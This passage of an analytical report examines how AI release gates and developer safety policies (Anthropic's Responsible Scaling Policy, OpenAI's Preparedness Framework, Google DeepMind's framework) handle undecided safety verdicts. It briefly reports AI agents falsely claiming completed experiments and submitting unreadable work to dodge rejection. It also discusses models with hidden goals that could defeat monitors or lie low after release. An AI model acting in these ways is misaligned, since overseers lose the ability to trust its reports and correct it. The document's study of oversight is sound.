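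In the main system, a language model judges each piece of evidence, and an ordinary program then applies the rules to assign the final status. When Yue and colleagues gave the language model the same evidence and the complete rules and had it assign the status instead, the share of bad claims marked as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. Combining verdicts takes only a few lines of code, so there is little reason to leave it to a model.

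### Keeping verdicts apart

A combined verdict does not show which claim failed. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes reporting two verdicts side by side for each action an AI agent takes. The first is based on the agent's log and is "Authorised", "Unauthorised" or "Indeterminate". The second is about the machine that ran the agent and is based on a security chip's signed measurement of the software the machine loaded. It is "Attested" if the measurement matches the expected one, "Contested" if it does not, and "Expired" if the evidence is out of date. This kind of evidence could help an outsider check claim A without relying entirely on the developer's word.

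Sokolov is most interested in the pair "Authorised, Contested", in which the log looks correct but the machine was not running what the operator claimed. Combining the verdicts with Kleene's "and" would give "refuted" for both this pair and "Unauthorised, Attested", although the operator should investigate the machine in the first case and the permissions in the second. The platform verdict has no separate term for evidence that is recent but inconclusive, and a working system would probably need one.

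The design has had only a small trial, on a security chip simulated in software. Changing the measurement representing the model produced the verdict "Contested", and replaying an old signed report produced "Expired". The log's verdict was "Authorised" throughout, so the trial covered three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts.

### Averages and hard blocks

Averaging the verdicts into a score, as some developers may prefer, can hide a failure. Suppose a verified claim counts as 1, an undecided claim as ½ and a refuted claim as 0. The chat model, with A and B verified and C and D undecided, scores 75%. Suppose a second model has A, B and D verified but C refuted, because testers have obtained serious help with biological weapons from it. It also scores 75%, so both models would pass a release threshold of 70%.

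*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a scoring system meant to avoid this problem. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the system. The system gives an agent four scores from 0 to 100, for its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. It then takes their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product if they are equally weighted. A low score reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, but often not enough to fail the agent. An agent with three scores of 95 and one of 40 has an ordinary average of 81 and a geometric mean of 77, so it would pass a threshold of 70 either way.

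The system therefore adds *hard blocks*, conditions that prevent release whatever the average is. They include a critical safety failure, a prohibited use and missing evidence of mandatory compliance. If any applies, the system caps the final score just below the threshold for release. With a threshold of 70 and a margin of one point, an agent with an average of 90 and a critical safety failure would score 69. The system also caps the score of an agent with too little evidence in any of the four areas, which blocks release until somebody supplies the missing evidence.

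For the conditions on the list, this amounts to Kleene's "and" followed by a fail-closed gate. The average matters only for agents that get past the blocks. A capped score of 69 looks like a near miss and could mislead someone who saw only the number, so the system's "Blocked" label needs to stay next to it. A hard block works only for failures that somebody anticipated and listed. Any other serious defect goes into the average, where good scores elsewhere can outweigh it.

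## What software gates do with an undecided result

Whoever builds a release gate has to choose what it does after an undecided verdict. Engineers made this choice long ago in several widely used systems, and they did not all choose the same way.

### Databases and access control

In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a condition is usually "unknown" if it depends on a missing value. Suppose a developer keeps a table of models and their measured harm rates, and one model has no rate because nobody has tested it. A query for models "WHERE harm_rate < 0.01" leaves that model out, because WHERE keeps a row only if the condition is true. But if the developer makes the same condition a CHECK constraint on the table, a rule checked against every row, the database accepts the untested model, because under the SQL standard a row violates a CHECK constraint only if the condition is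 false.

The query is fail-closed and the constraint is fail-open, even though the condition, the row and the verdict are the same. Both choices suit their usual purposes, since someone searching a table wants rows that are known to match, and a database shouldn't reject a record just because a field is still empty. But a developer who used the constraint as a release gate would give every untested model a soft pass. Adding a NOT NULL constraint fixes this by requiring a value.

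A search for models that fail the condition, "WHERE NOT (harm_rate < 0.01)", also leaves out the untested model, because the negation of "unknown" is "unknown". A report that lists the passing and failing models would therefore omit it, which could mislead readers.

XACML, a standard language for access-control policies, separates evaluating a policy from enforcing the result. One component evaluates the policy and returns "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" or "Indeterminate". "Indeterminate" means that it could not evaluate the request, for example because of a missing attribute or a network error. Another component, the enforcement point, then grants or refuses access. Under version 3.0 of the standard, a deny-biased enforcement point grants access only on "Permit", while a permit-biased one refuses access only on "Deny" and therefore grants it on "Indeterminate". The standard also describes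 a basic enforcement point but does not define what it should do after "Indeterminate".

With this arrangement, an organisation can change how it treats undecided requests without changing how it evaluates them. But nobody can tell from the policy alone what will happen to an undecided request. The same is true of a release gate, so a developer that publishes its safety criteria should also publish what it does when it cannot tell whether a model meets them.

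### Test results and skipped checks

TTCN-3, a language for testing communications equipment, has the verdicts "pass", "inconc" (inconclusive) and "fail". As a test runs, its verdict can only get worse. A later "pass" cannot replace "inconc", but a later "fail" can. A separate verdict, "error", overrides all the others and means that the test itself malfunctioned, which distinguishes a broken test from one that ran properly but did not settle the question. Although "inconc" ranks below "pass", whoever uses the results decides whether a manufacturer may sell a product with an inconclusive result.

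On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a project can require certain checks before anyone merges a change. According to GitHub's documentation, a required check is satisfied if its status is successful, skipped or neutral. This lets programmers skip irrelevant checks, such as a test of the payment system after someone corrects a spelling mistake in the manual. But GitHub treats a check skipped by mistake the same way, so a required safety test could satisfy the requirement without running.

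How a project skips a check also affects whether GitHub allows a merge. If a condition skips one job within an automated workflow, GitHub reports the job as successful and allows the merge, but if a filter on file names skips the whole workflow, the required check stays "pending" and blocks the merge. Two engineers who both consider a test unnecessary could therefore get opposite results.

### Gates that require evidence

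Most gates for AI work withhold approval when evidence is missing. One example is AGO, which an IT consulting firm uses to decide whether a new version of a client's question-answering system may replace the old one. According to *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026), the gate can promote the new version, send it to manual review, block it, or return "not evaluable". A test case with no results is not evaluable. If every case is not evaluable, so is the whole run. If only some are, the run goes to manual review unless another case blocks it.

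AGO uses a language model to score some of the answers. If the model's output is not a valid score, AGO marks the check as failed, records the reason, and sends the case to a person. Zeloni and colleagues point out that if AGO silently recorded a zero instead, nobody could tell whether the scoring had failed or the answer was catastrophically bad.

They say that missing evidence can never lead to promotion, but their formula promotes a case if it has at least one result and none of the results that count is a failure. A check that crashed without leaving a record would not prevent promotion if another check had passed. The guarantee therefore depends on every check reporting its own failure.

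Zeloni and colleagues tested the language-model judge and a statistical comparison of the old and new versions, but not the rule on missing evidence. The cheaper of two judges, gpt-4.1-nano, had only about a 60% chance of scoring a well-supported answer above a poorly supported one, where guessing would give 50%. Yet all 1,200 of its test results were in the correct format, so the rule for invalid scores would not have rejected any of them. The stronger judge, gpt-4o, scored 78% overall on the same measure, ranging from 62% to 88% across datasets. AGO therefore requires people to compare a judge with human labels in each new setting before its scores can influence a decision.

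The statistical comparison estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. In its stricter setting, AGO sends the new version to manual review if this probability is at least 40%, and blocks it if the probability is at least 80%. In simulations with test sets of 20 to 200 cases, AGO promoted between 22% and 35% of new versions whose true pass rate was five points lower, depending on the size of the test set. A simple gate that compared only the observed pass rates promoted between 29% and 42% of them. AGO also held back between 24% and 49% of the versions whose quality had not changed. With the review threshold raised from 40% to 50%, AGO promoted about as many of the worse versions as the simple gate did.

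AGO therefore blocks a new version when evidence is missing but is more permissive when evidence is weak. It promotes the new version unless the evidence of a decline is strong enough, even if the version hasn't been shown to be as good as the old one. A test with 20 cases often can't provide strong enough evidence of a decline.

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that checks AI agents' reports that they have completed a piece of research. EviBound's final gate looks up the experiment's record on a server and checks that the experiment finished and produced the promised files. If the gate cannot reach the server, it returns "VERIFICATION_FAILED" with a message stating the cause. It returns the same verdict if the server has no record of the experiment.

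Blocking the report is sensible whether a record is missing or the server is unreachable. But a missing record suggests that the agent may have reported an experiment that never took place, while an unreachable server is no evidence about the agent. The two cases also call for different responses, and EviBound tries to regenerate missing evidence but stops retrying if the server is unreachable. Because the verdict is the same in both cases, EviBound has to use the message to tell them apart.

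Chen reports that agents made false claims on all eight test tasks without any gate, on two with only the final gate, and on none when another gate also checked their plans before they started. This is weak evidence, since each system attempted each task once, with one language model, and two of the paper's tables give different counts, five and six, of the tasks verified with only the final gate. The count of two false claims is also doubtful, because by Chen's account the final gate correctly blocked both. The gate that checks plans may still save time by rejecting bad ones early, but these results don't show that it is needed to stop false claims.

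### Deciding whether the work or the checker failed

*Bounded Loops* has a rule for separating faults in an agent's work from faults in the checker. Suppose a gate stops because it cannot read a file. If the agent wrote the file, the agent should try again. If the file contains reference data that the agent may not change, retrying is pointless and the run should stop, even though the error message could be the same.

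The rule uses a list, written before the run, of files that the agent may not change. The gate may report "incapacity" only if one of those files is missing or unreadable, or if somebody started the gate incorrectly. Otherwise it must accept or reject the work, so an agent cannot avoid a rejection by submitting something unreadable.

Even with a third verdict, a gate may accept an empty submission if its checks can pass with nothing to examine. For example, a gate that looks for invalid citations will find none in a blank document. *Bounded Loops* calls such checks "vacuous" and reports 47 gates with this defect in its authors' own catalogue, all in code that had already passed review. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged submissions, but they accepted 23.3% of submissions damaged in new ways.

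For the chat model, the developer would be responsible for its own test report but not for a government institute's server. If the report is empty, the gate should reject it and require another. If the server crashes, the institute should repair it and rerun the test.

### Asking a person

When a fact is missing, the software can also ask someone for it. İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, tested this approach on setting up sensors in machinery. The system must determine which quantity a sensor measures and which direction counts as positive. Getting the direction wrong can make a control system amplify errors instead of correcting them. A parser or a small language model proposes a plan, and a separate rule-based gate releases it only if both facts follow from the written requirements. If either fact is missing, the system may ask the user one question, add the answer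 to the requirements, and try again.

The main test had 144 tasks, of which 48 had no correct plan because the requirements were incomplete or contradictory. The language model received 22 of those 48 and marked a plan as ready for 21 of them. The gate rejected all 21. In total, the gate released 83 plans, none of them wrong, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.5% on the rate of false releases. İşcan later recorded one false release among 146 on tasks outside the main test, a rate of about 0.7%, which is compatible with the earlier bound.

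The main test also used a simulated user who always answered correctly. In a separate test with wrong answers, the gate released the resulting plan in 169 of 431 cases (39%). The gate can reject a wrong answer only if the requirements rule it out, and the system asks about a fact because the requirements may not settle it. Most releases probably depended on the user's answers, because the original requirements supplied both facts in only 13 of the 96 tasks that had a correct plan.

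The gate checked that the plan followed from the requirements and the user's answer, but did not check the answer itself. A developer could make the same mistake by marking claim C as verified because an employee said the training data contained nothing useful about weapons. The employee's statement is a separate claim that needs its own entry and verdict.

A person can also make the decision instead of supplying a fact. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, describes a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The software divided the part into a mesh of small elements to calculate the stresses. These were favourable, but there was too little evidence that a finer mesh would give similar values. Criteria fixed before the analysis required that evidence, so the stress checks did not pass and went to an engineer for judgement.

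An engineer may have good reasons to accept an undecided result, but accepting it does not verify it. Tan writes that recorded human acceptance gives authority to a decision but does not make it correct. So if a manager releases a chat model despite an undecided claim, the record should still show the claim as undecided, along with the manager's name and reasons.

### What each verdict permits

*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for publishing claims prepared with AI. It requires six checks, including whether the evidence supports the claim and whether a person approved the exact version to be published. Each check ends in "pass", "fail" or "cannot verify". Either "fail" or "cannot verify" blocks publication, but the protocol forbids recording "cannot verify" as "fail".

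The protocol also distinguishes an honest admission from a result. If a publisher declares that it did not measure something and the evidence confirms this, the disclosure check can pass. Similarly, a developer could verify the claim "we did not test for hidden goals" while claim D stayed undecided.

Tiltack and colleagues tested the rules mainly on computer models of the protocol. The models covered 110,764 safe states, and 76 deliberately unsafe set-ups produced the expected problems. Nobody has yet tested the protocol independently or in ordinary use.

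Case applies a similar rule to audits of record systems. An "indeterminate" result leaves a system with the same standing as one nobody has examined, so its operator cannot claim it conforms. Case notes that privacy, security and trade-secret restrictions often prevent auditors from reaching a verdict. If auditors reported these results together with passes, a system that nobody could examine would appear to have passed.

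The table combines the rules from these designs, but whether an undecided claim should block release still depends on the gate's default.

| Verdict | What it permits | What it forbids | What it requires next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Relying on the claim for the version and conditions tested | Relying on it for a changed version without checking what the change affects | A new check when something the claim depends on changes |
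| Refuted | Repairing the system, or replacing the claim with a weaker one | Relying on the claim, or repeating the test on the same version until it passes | A fresh test of the repaired system |
| Undecided: too little evidence | More tests, or a decision by an authorised person | Reporting the claim as verified or refuted | A record of what evidence is missing |
| Undecided: the check broke | Running the check again on the same version | Counting the fault for or against the system | Repair of the check |
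| Undecided: unverifiable | A decision that does not rely on the claim | Repeating a check that cannot settle it | A narrower claim, a new method, or a different argument for release |

### Why the log should keep refuted and undecided apart

Suppose a fail-closed gate blocked 20 releases in a year, 15 because the test server crashed and five because testers found dangerous behaviour. If the log records only "blocked", the developer might spend months retraining models when it mostly needed a better server. Engineers used to server faults might also dismiss a real finding as another fault, which would be more dangerous.

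The distinction also affects which repeat tests are legitimate. Rerunning a test after a server crash is usually fair, but rerunning it because the model failed, and reporting only the second result, makes a false release more likely. A reviewer who sees two attempts and a pass cannot tell which happened unless the log records the first verdict and its cause.

Mixing up the verdicts can also distort the gate's error rate. Before *Bounded Loops* adopted its rule, 24 of its checkers reported incapacity when an agent's work was empty or malformed. In a test with 233 deliberately damaged submissions, this removed 84 from the calculation. The error rate on the remaining 149 looked perfect, but some gates had not judged a single submission. Counting the 84 as correct rejections would also have been misleading, because the gates had not judged them. The log should therefore give the share of cases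 decided alongside the error rate.

People outside the company may also need to know whether the claim was refuted or left undecided. If testers refute claim C by getting serious help with a biological weapon from the model, anyone already using the same model has an urgent reason to restrict it. Those users learn almost nothing new about the danger if C is undecided because a contractor missed a deadline.

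### How a verdict expires

A verified claim can become undecided when the model changes, because the evidence describes the old version. The new version may be just as safe, but nobody has shown that it is. GitHub deals with this by attaching each check result to a particular version of the code, so a new version has to pass its required checks again.

Tiltack and colleagues give the example of an editor who changes the meaning of a sentence after somebody has approved the text. The approval is still a genuine record of a decision about the old version, but it cannot authorise the new one. The approval check fails if the protocol establishes that the versions differ in substance, and ends in "cannot verify" if the protocol cannot compare them. Both results block publication.

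Repeating every test after every change would take a lot of resources. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes recording which configuration each piece of evidence describes, what the evidence depends on, and when it expires. A change would then invalidate only the evidence that depends on the changed part. Srivastava presents this as an untested proposal.

The next table applies the idea to the chat model. It assumes that claims A, B and C were all verified at first, and that testers checked B with the output filter in place and C without it.

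| Event | A: released model and settings match those tested | B: complies with under 1% of harmful requests | C: lacks the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains and releases the model | Refuted | Undecided | Undecided |
| The developer replaces the output filter | Refuted | Undecided | Verified |
| Researchers find a much better way to draw out hidden abilities | Verified | Verified | Undecided |

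In the last row, the verdict on C lapses even though the developer has changed nothing. The original testers failed to get dangerous help from the model, and the new method is a reason to doubt that they tried hard enough. The verdict on B is unaffected unless the new method involves the kind of request that B covers.

This approach works only if somebody has identified the dependencies correctly. If the developer forgets that B depends on the filter, the log will still show B as verified after the filter changes. Tiltack and colleagues concede that their protocol cannot discover undeclared dependencies. An expiry date only limits how long the verdict could be wrong.

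The verifier can change too. AGO ties its validation of a judge to the exact model, instructions and score threshold, because companies that host language models may update them without notice. If any of these changes, the developer has to validate the judge again. Scores from the old judge may still be sound, but the developer can't assume that the new judge is as accurate.

In Case's audit, a longer history of changes can turn a pass into a failure, but it cannot remove a failure already found. So as long as the system stays the same, the auditor has to recheck only passes when the history grows.

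If the developer changes the system, however, a refuted claim can also become undecided, because the change may have fixed the problem. A developer whose model had just failed could therefore get it through a fail-open gate by making a trivial change, since the claim would be undecided for the untested new version. To prevent this, the gate should keep blocking the model until a fresh test verifies the claim that failed, even if it gives other undecided claims a soft pass.

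## What developers do when a danger cannot be ruled out

When some of the largest AI developers could not rule out that a model had a dangerous ability, they chose a form of restricted release. They released the model with the safeguards it would need if it had the ability. For the chat model, this would mean leaving claim C undecided and relying on S, the claim about its safeguards.

This lets a developer act before the evidence about the ability is available. But someone still has to verify the safeguards, which is easier for some dangers than for others.

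### Anthropic's duty to rule out a danger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, states this rule clearly. It set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company would need stronger safeguards. The safeguards were grouped into numbered AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, each with one part on deployment and one on security, and ASL-2 was the baseline.

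| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Probably ASL-4, with details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
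| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speeding up the growth of AI abilities | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

To keep a model under the ASL-2 standard, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below each threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a long period when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

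To show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic had to do four things:

- map the most likely and most damaging ways to misuse the ability;
- run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the skills, and check that its failures did not come from faults in the tests;
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw out useful help, even from a version without safety training;
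- forecast informally whether further training or better methods would change the results before the next round of tests.

The 2023 version of the policy relied on tests specified in advance, with a sixfold margin for further scaling. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a general duty to make the case, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. On a page recording the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) also concedes that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. The new duty was more realistic, but it gave the company more room for judgement after the results came in. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough.

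After assuming that a model had crossed one threshold, Anthropic still had to show that the next threshold was far enough away and that the new safeguards worked. If it could not show that the safeguards worked, it would restrict deployment and further scaling. It could first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for some topics. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model, or delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) if it could not secure them. The policy was therefore fail-closed for the safeguards, but uncertainty about the model's ability did not by itself restrict deployment.

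### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, having kept all its earlier models under ASL-2. *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model's abilities required ASL-3.

Anthropic could respond this way because it had started work on the safeguards early. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began in anticipation of future models, when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Without that preparation, Anthropic would have had to use interim measures or delay the release after the same undecided verdict.

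A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Both get the same safeguards. But Anthropic called its decision to apply them "precautionary and provisional", so it could remove them if later evidence showed that the model was well below the threshold. It also didn't claim that models of this strength are dangerous, a claim other developers might have used in judging their own models.

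The commenter accepted the post's complaint that Anthropic had changed an initial commitment. Anthropic's own record shows two such changes that spring. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that a weapons disaster was more likely to involve many users getting around the filters than someone stealing the model. This is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month it first released a model under it.

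### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risks. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes this as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

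OpenAI took the same precaution for cyberattacks in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes the coding model as the first the company launched and treated as High in that area. Restrictions are harder to design for cyber abilities than for weapons, because people who defend computer systems need many of the same skills as people who attack them.

Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty that month with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had reached the top of Anthropic's cyber tests, and internal testing showed signs of abilities that the company had not expected until later. A rule about undecided claims only applies to dangers that have a formal threshold. Anthropic's policy had none for cyber abilities, so this uncertainty did not trigger any particular set of safeguards. Anthropic responded by investing in harder tests and more monitoring for misuse.

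Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, with alert thresholds below them so that tests can give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the dangerous level and prepares a response. This leaves more to judgement than Anthropic's 2025 rule, under which the company had to assume the danger was present unless it could show otherwise. An alert threshold also has to be low enough to allow for abilities that the testers failed to draw out.

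One of Anthropic's tests had a middle zone. On long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted as evidence that a model was below CBRN-3, and a score above 80% as evidence that it had the ability. A score in between required more evaluation. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one task and 90% on the other. The 79% was just inside the middle zone, but Anthropic took the cautious reading and described it as being at the upper threshold.

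### Claude Opus 4.6 and the automated researcher

Opus 4.6 was a harder case for the AI R&D-4 threshold. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would let it say confidently that a model could not replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. In another test, using the experimental scaffold, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model still failed some tests, including one that required it to write a compiler, a program that translates code, for an unfamiliar language. It passed 66% of the complex cases in that test, short of the required 90%.

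The survey of 16 employees therefore mattered most. It asked whether the model, given better tools, could probably become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, 11 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent. All five had either used a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the final count, none of the 16 thought the model was likely to meet the standard.

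The follow-up was reasonable but one-sided, because Anthropic reported no similar conversations with the other 11, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question. Anthropic also hadn't set how many positive answers would stop it from ruling out the ability. The employees had very different experiences of the model, with estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranging from 30% to 700%.

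Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. But it also wrote that it was in a "gray zone", that the margin was unclear, and that the case was more tenuous than for any earlier model. Its policy required a model to be far enough below the threshold, and an unclear margin does not meet that standard.

In practice, Anthropic came close to treating the model as if it had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing it required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case about misaligned goals. Anthropic had promised to write such a case for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on assessments it called "more subjective than we would like". This was a sensible way to avoid a borderline judgement, but Anthropic published the resulting Sabotage Risk Report on 10 February, a few days after releasing the model, so outsiders could not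 examine the case beforehand.

The CBRN-4 threshold was also difficult to rule out. Anthropic wrote that it was still substantially uncertain, partly because it had limited access to information about the people who might build such weapons. Its automated biology tests had mostly stopped being informative, so it relied on experts and on trials with people. In one trial, PhD biologists tried to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18.

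Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 errors as a warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which made the warning easier to avoid. The change made no difference here because the average, 6.6, was above both thresholds. But an average of three would have been a warning sign only under the old threshold.

Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CBRN-4 and released it under ASL-3. The errors in the trial support that decision. However, acting as though the model had crossed would have been much harder than for AI R&D-4, where it required one more report. For CBRN-4, it would probably have required ASL-4 safeguards, which the policy had not yet specified. Developers may be more willing to assume the worst when doing so requires less of them.

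### Anthropic's new policy

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with a complete rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). One reason was that verdicts on biological risk had stayed undecided. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available, so waiting for better evidence may never settle the claim for the newest model.

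The other main reason was competition. If Anthropic paused to improve its safeguards and other companies did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. For dangerous abilities, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, but it does not promise to meet that standard if other developers do not.

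The table compares version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| What Anthropic cannot establish | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| That the model is far enough below a threshold | Act as though the model has crossed it | Discuss in a published Risk Report whether Anthropic believes the model has crossed it |
| That the safeguards are good enough | Restrict deployment and further scaling | Explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and delay only in certain cases |
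| That no competitor will soon have an equally dangerous model | No effect on the duty | No commitment to delay |

The last row matters most. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay to contain catastrophic risk if it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has good safeguards, it commits to delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment applies if it has neither kind of evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell. Anthropic used to treat uncertainty about a model as a reason for stronger safeguards, but now it has no commitment to delay when it is too uncertain about its competitors.

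Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) described the change as the end of Anthropic's pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. Transformer covered it under the title *The end of voluntary pauses*. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and version 3.4 adds that it would strongly consider pausing even when no commitment applies. These statements give outsiders little to hold Anthropic to, because a company is always free to pause.

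The argument from competition has some force, because a pause by one careful company could leave development to others, but Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. Every other developer could make the same argument. If they all did, nobody would pause, even if each would prefer a general slowdown.

The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against biological and chemical weapons, so what it did provisionally for Opus 4 has become a standing commitment. It must publish a risk assessment every three to six months and acknowledge high risks even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

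The rewrite, version 3.0, also removed the threshold that Opus 4.6 had nearly reached, which was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. The new threshold for automated research was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is probably doubling the speed of progress. A model can be in the grey zone for the old threshold and clearly below the new ones.

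Anthropic still examines the danger under a separate part of the policy, which covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. That part applies as soon as it is "plausible" that a widely used system could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, so an undecided verdict on this ability is enough to call for a safety argument. The ability to sabotage is a better trigger than the ability to replace a researcher, because a model might be able to sabotage research long before it could do a researcher's whole job.

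### GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's most serious case, Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that the company said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. This went further than its earlier precautions, which had concerned releases to customers. A model that can break into computer systems may be dangerous to its developer before customers have access.

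OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and began a limited rollout two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

By OpenAI's own assessment, the claim that Astra was below the Critical level therefore went from undecided to refuted in less than a month. OpenAI had already tightened its internal controls by then. If it had waited for a definite verdict, it would have continued for several weeks with controls it considered inadequate for such a model. Developers may therefore have little time to prepare precautions, although one case isn't enough to determine how often precautions are necessary.

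Astra also shows that a refuted claim about ability does not always stop a release. OpenAI relied on restrictions and refusals to control the danger, so safety depended on whether those worked.

### When the safeguards cannot be verified

Claims about filters and refusals are relatively easy to test, because skilled people can try to get around them and a success is usually easy to recognise. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and that it would find and fix weaknesses promptly. Anthropic again made the final judgement itself, and it set no pass mark for the tests because the right mark depended on the quality of its monitoring and how quickly it could respond.

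This kind of claim is much harder to establish for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the filters and a little extra training may undo the refusals. Anthropic noted that its attack tests might be impossible to pass for such a model. A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability would then have little basis for publishing the weights with safeguards, though it could still offer access through its own servers.

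The safeguards can also depend on another undecided claim, so assuming the worst about one threshold works only if the developer can rule out the next. ASL-3 security was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. The justification was that further tests should confirm that the model would not make those programmes much more dangerous, which is close to the claim that it is below CBRN-4. But Anthropic was substantially uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was below CBRN-4. If it was not, the security standard would not have covered some of the attackers who mattered most.

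Safeguards against misuse by users do not address a model's hidden goals. For those, the developer needs different safeguards, such as monitoring the model's actions and limiting its access to important systems. To verify these safeguards, the developer has to show that they would work against a model trying to defeat them.

The Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic combined its alignment assessment with arguments that the model could not undermine that assessment and that its training methods were unlikely to produce hidden goals. It considered none of the three sufficient alone.

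The claim about training relied partly on experience with Opus 4.5, which had been in wide use without warning signs. Anthropic acknowledged that this argument works only if the new model resembles the old one. It also asked Opus 4.5 to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power or pursue broad goals in the world. The scoring failed for a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18. These scores are weak evidence, because they too might be unreliable if Opus 4.5 had a hidden goal.

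Anthropic had better evidence from its attempts to create misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a model with a consistent hidden goal. In one study, researchers used heavy-handed methods to instill such a goal, then had to train the model further to stop it from revealing the goal. These results suggest that a well-hidden goal is unlikely to arise by accident. But most of the experiments used less capable models than Opus 4.6, so they are weaker evidence about what a more capable model might learn to hide.

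Anthropic also conceded that a misaligned model might do nothing suspicious for many months after release, to avoid getting caught. It thought this very unlikely without some earlier failure that would have revealed the risk. That judgement is reasonable, but no test in the report could confirm it.

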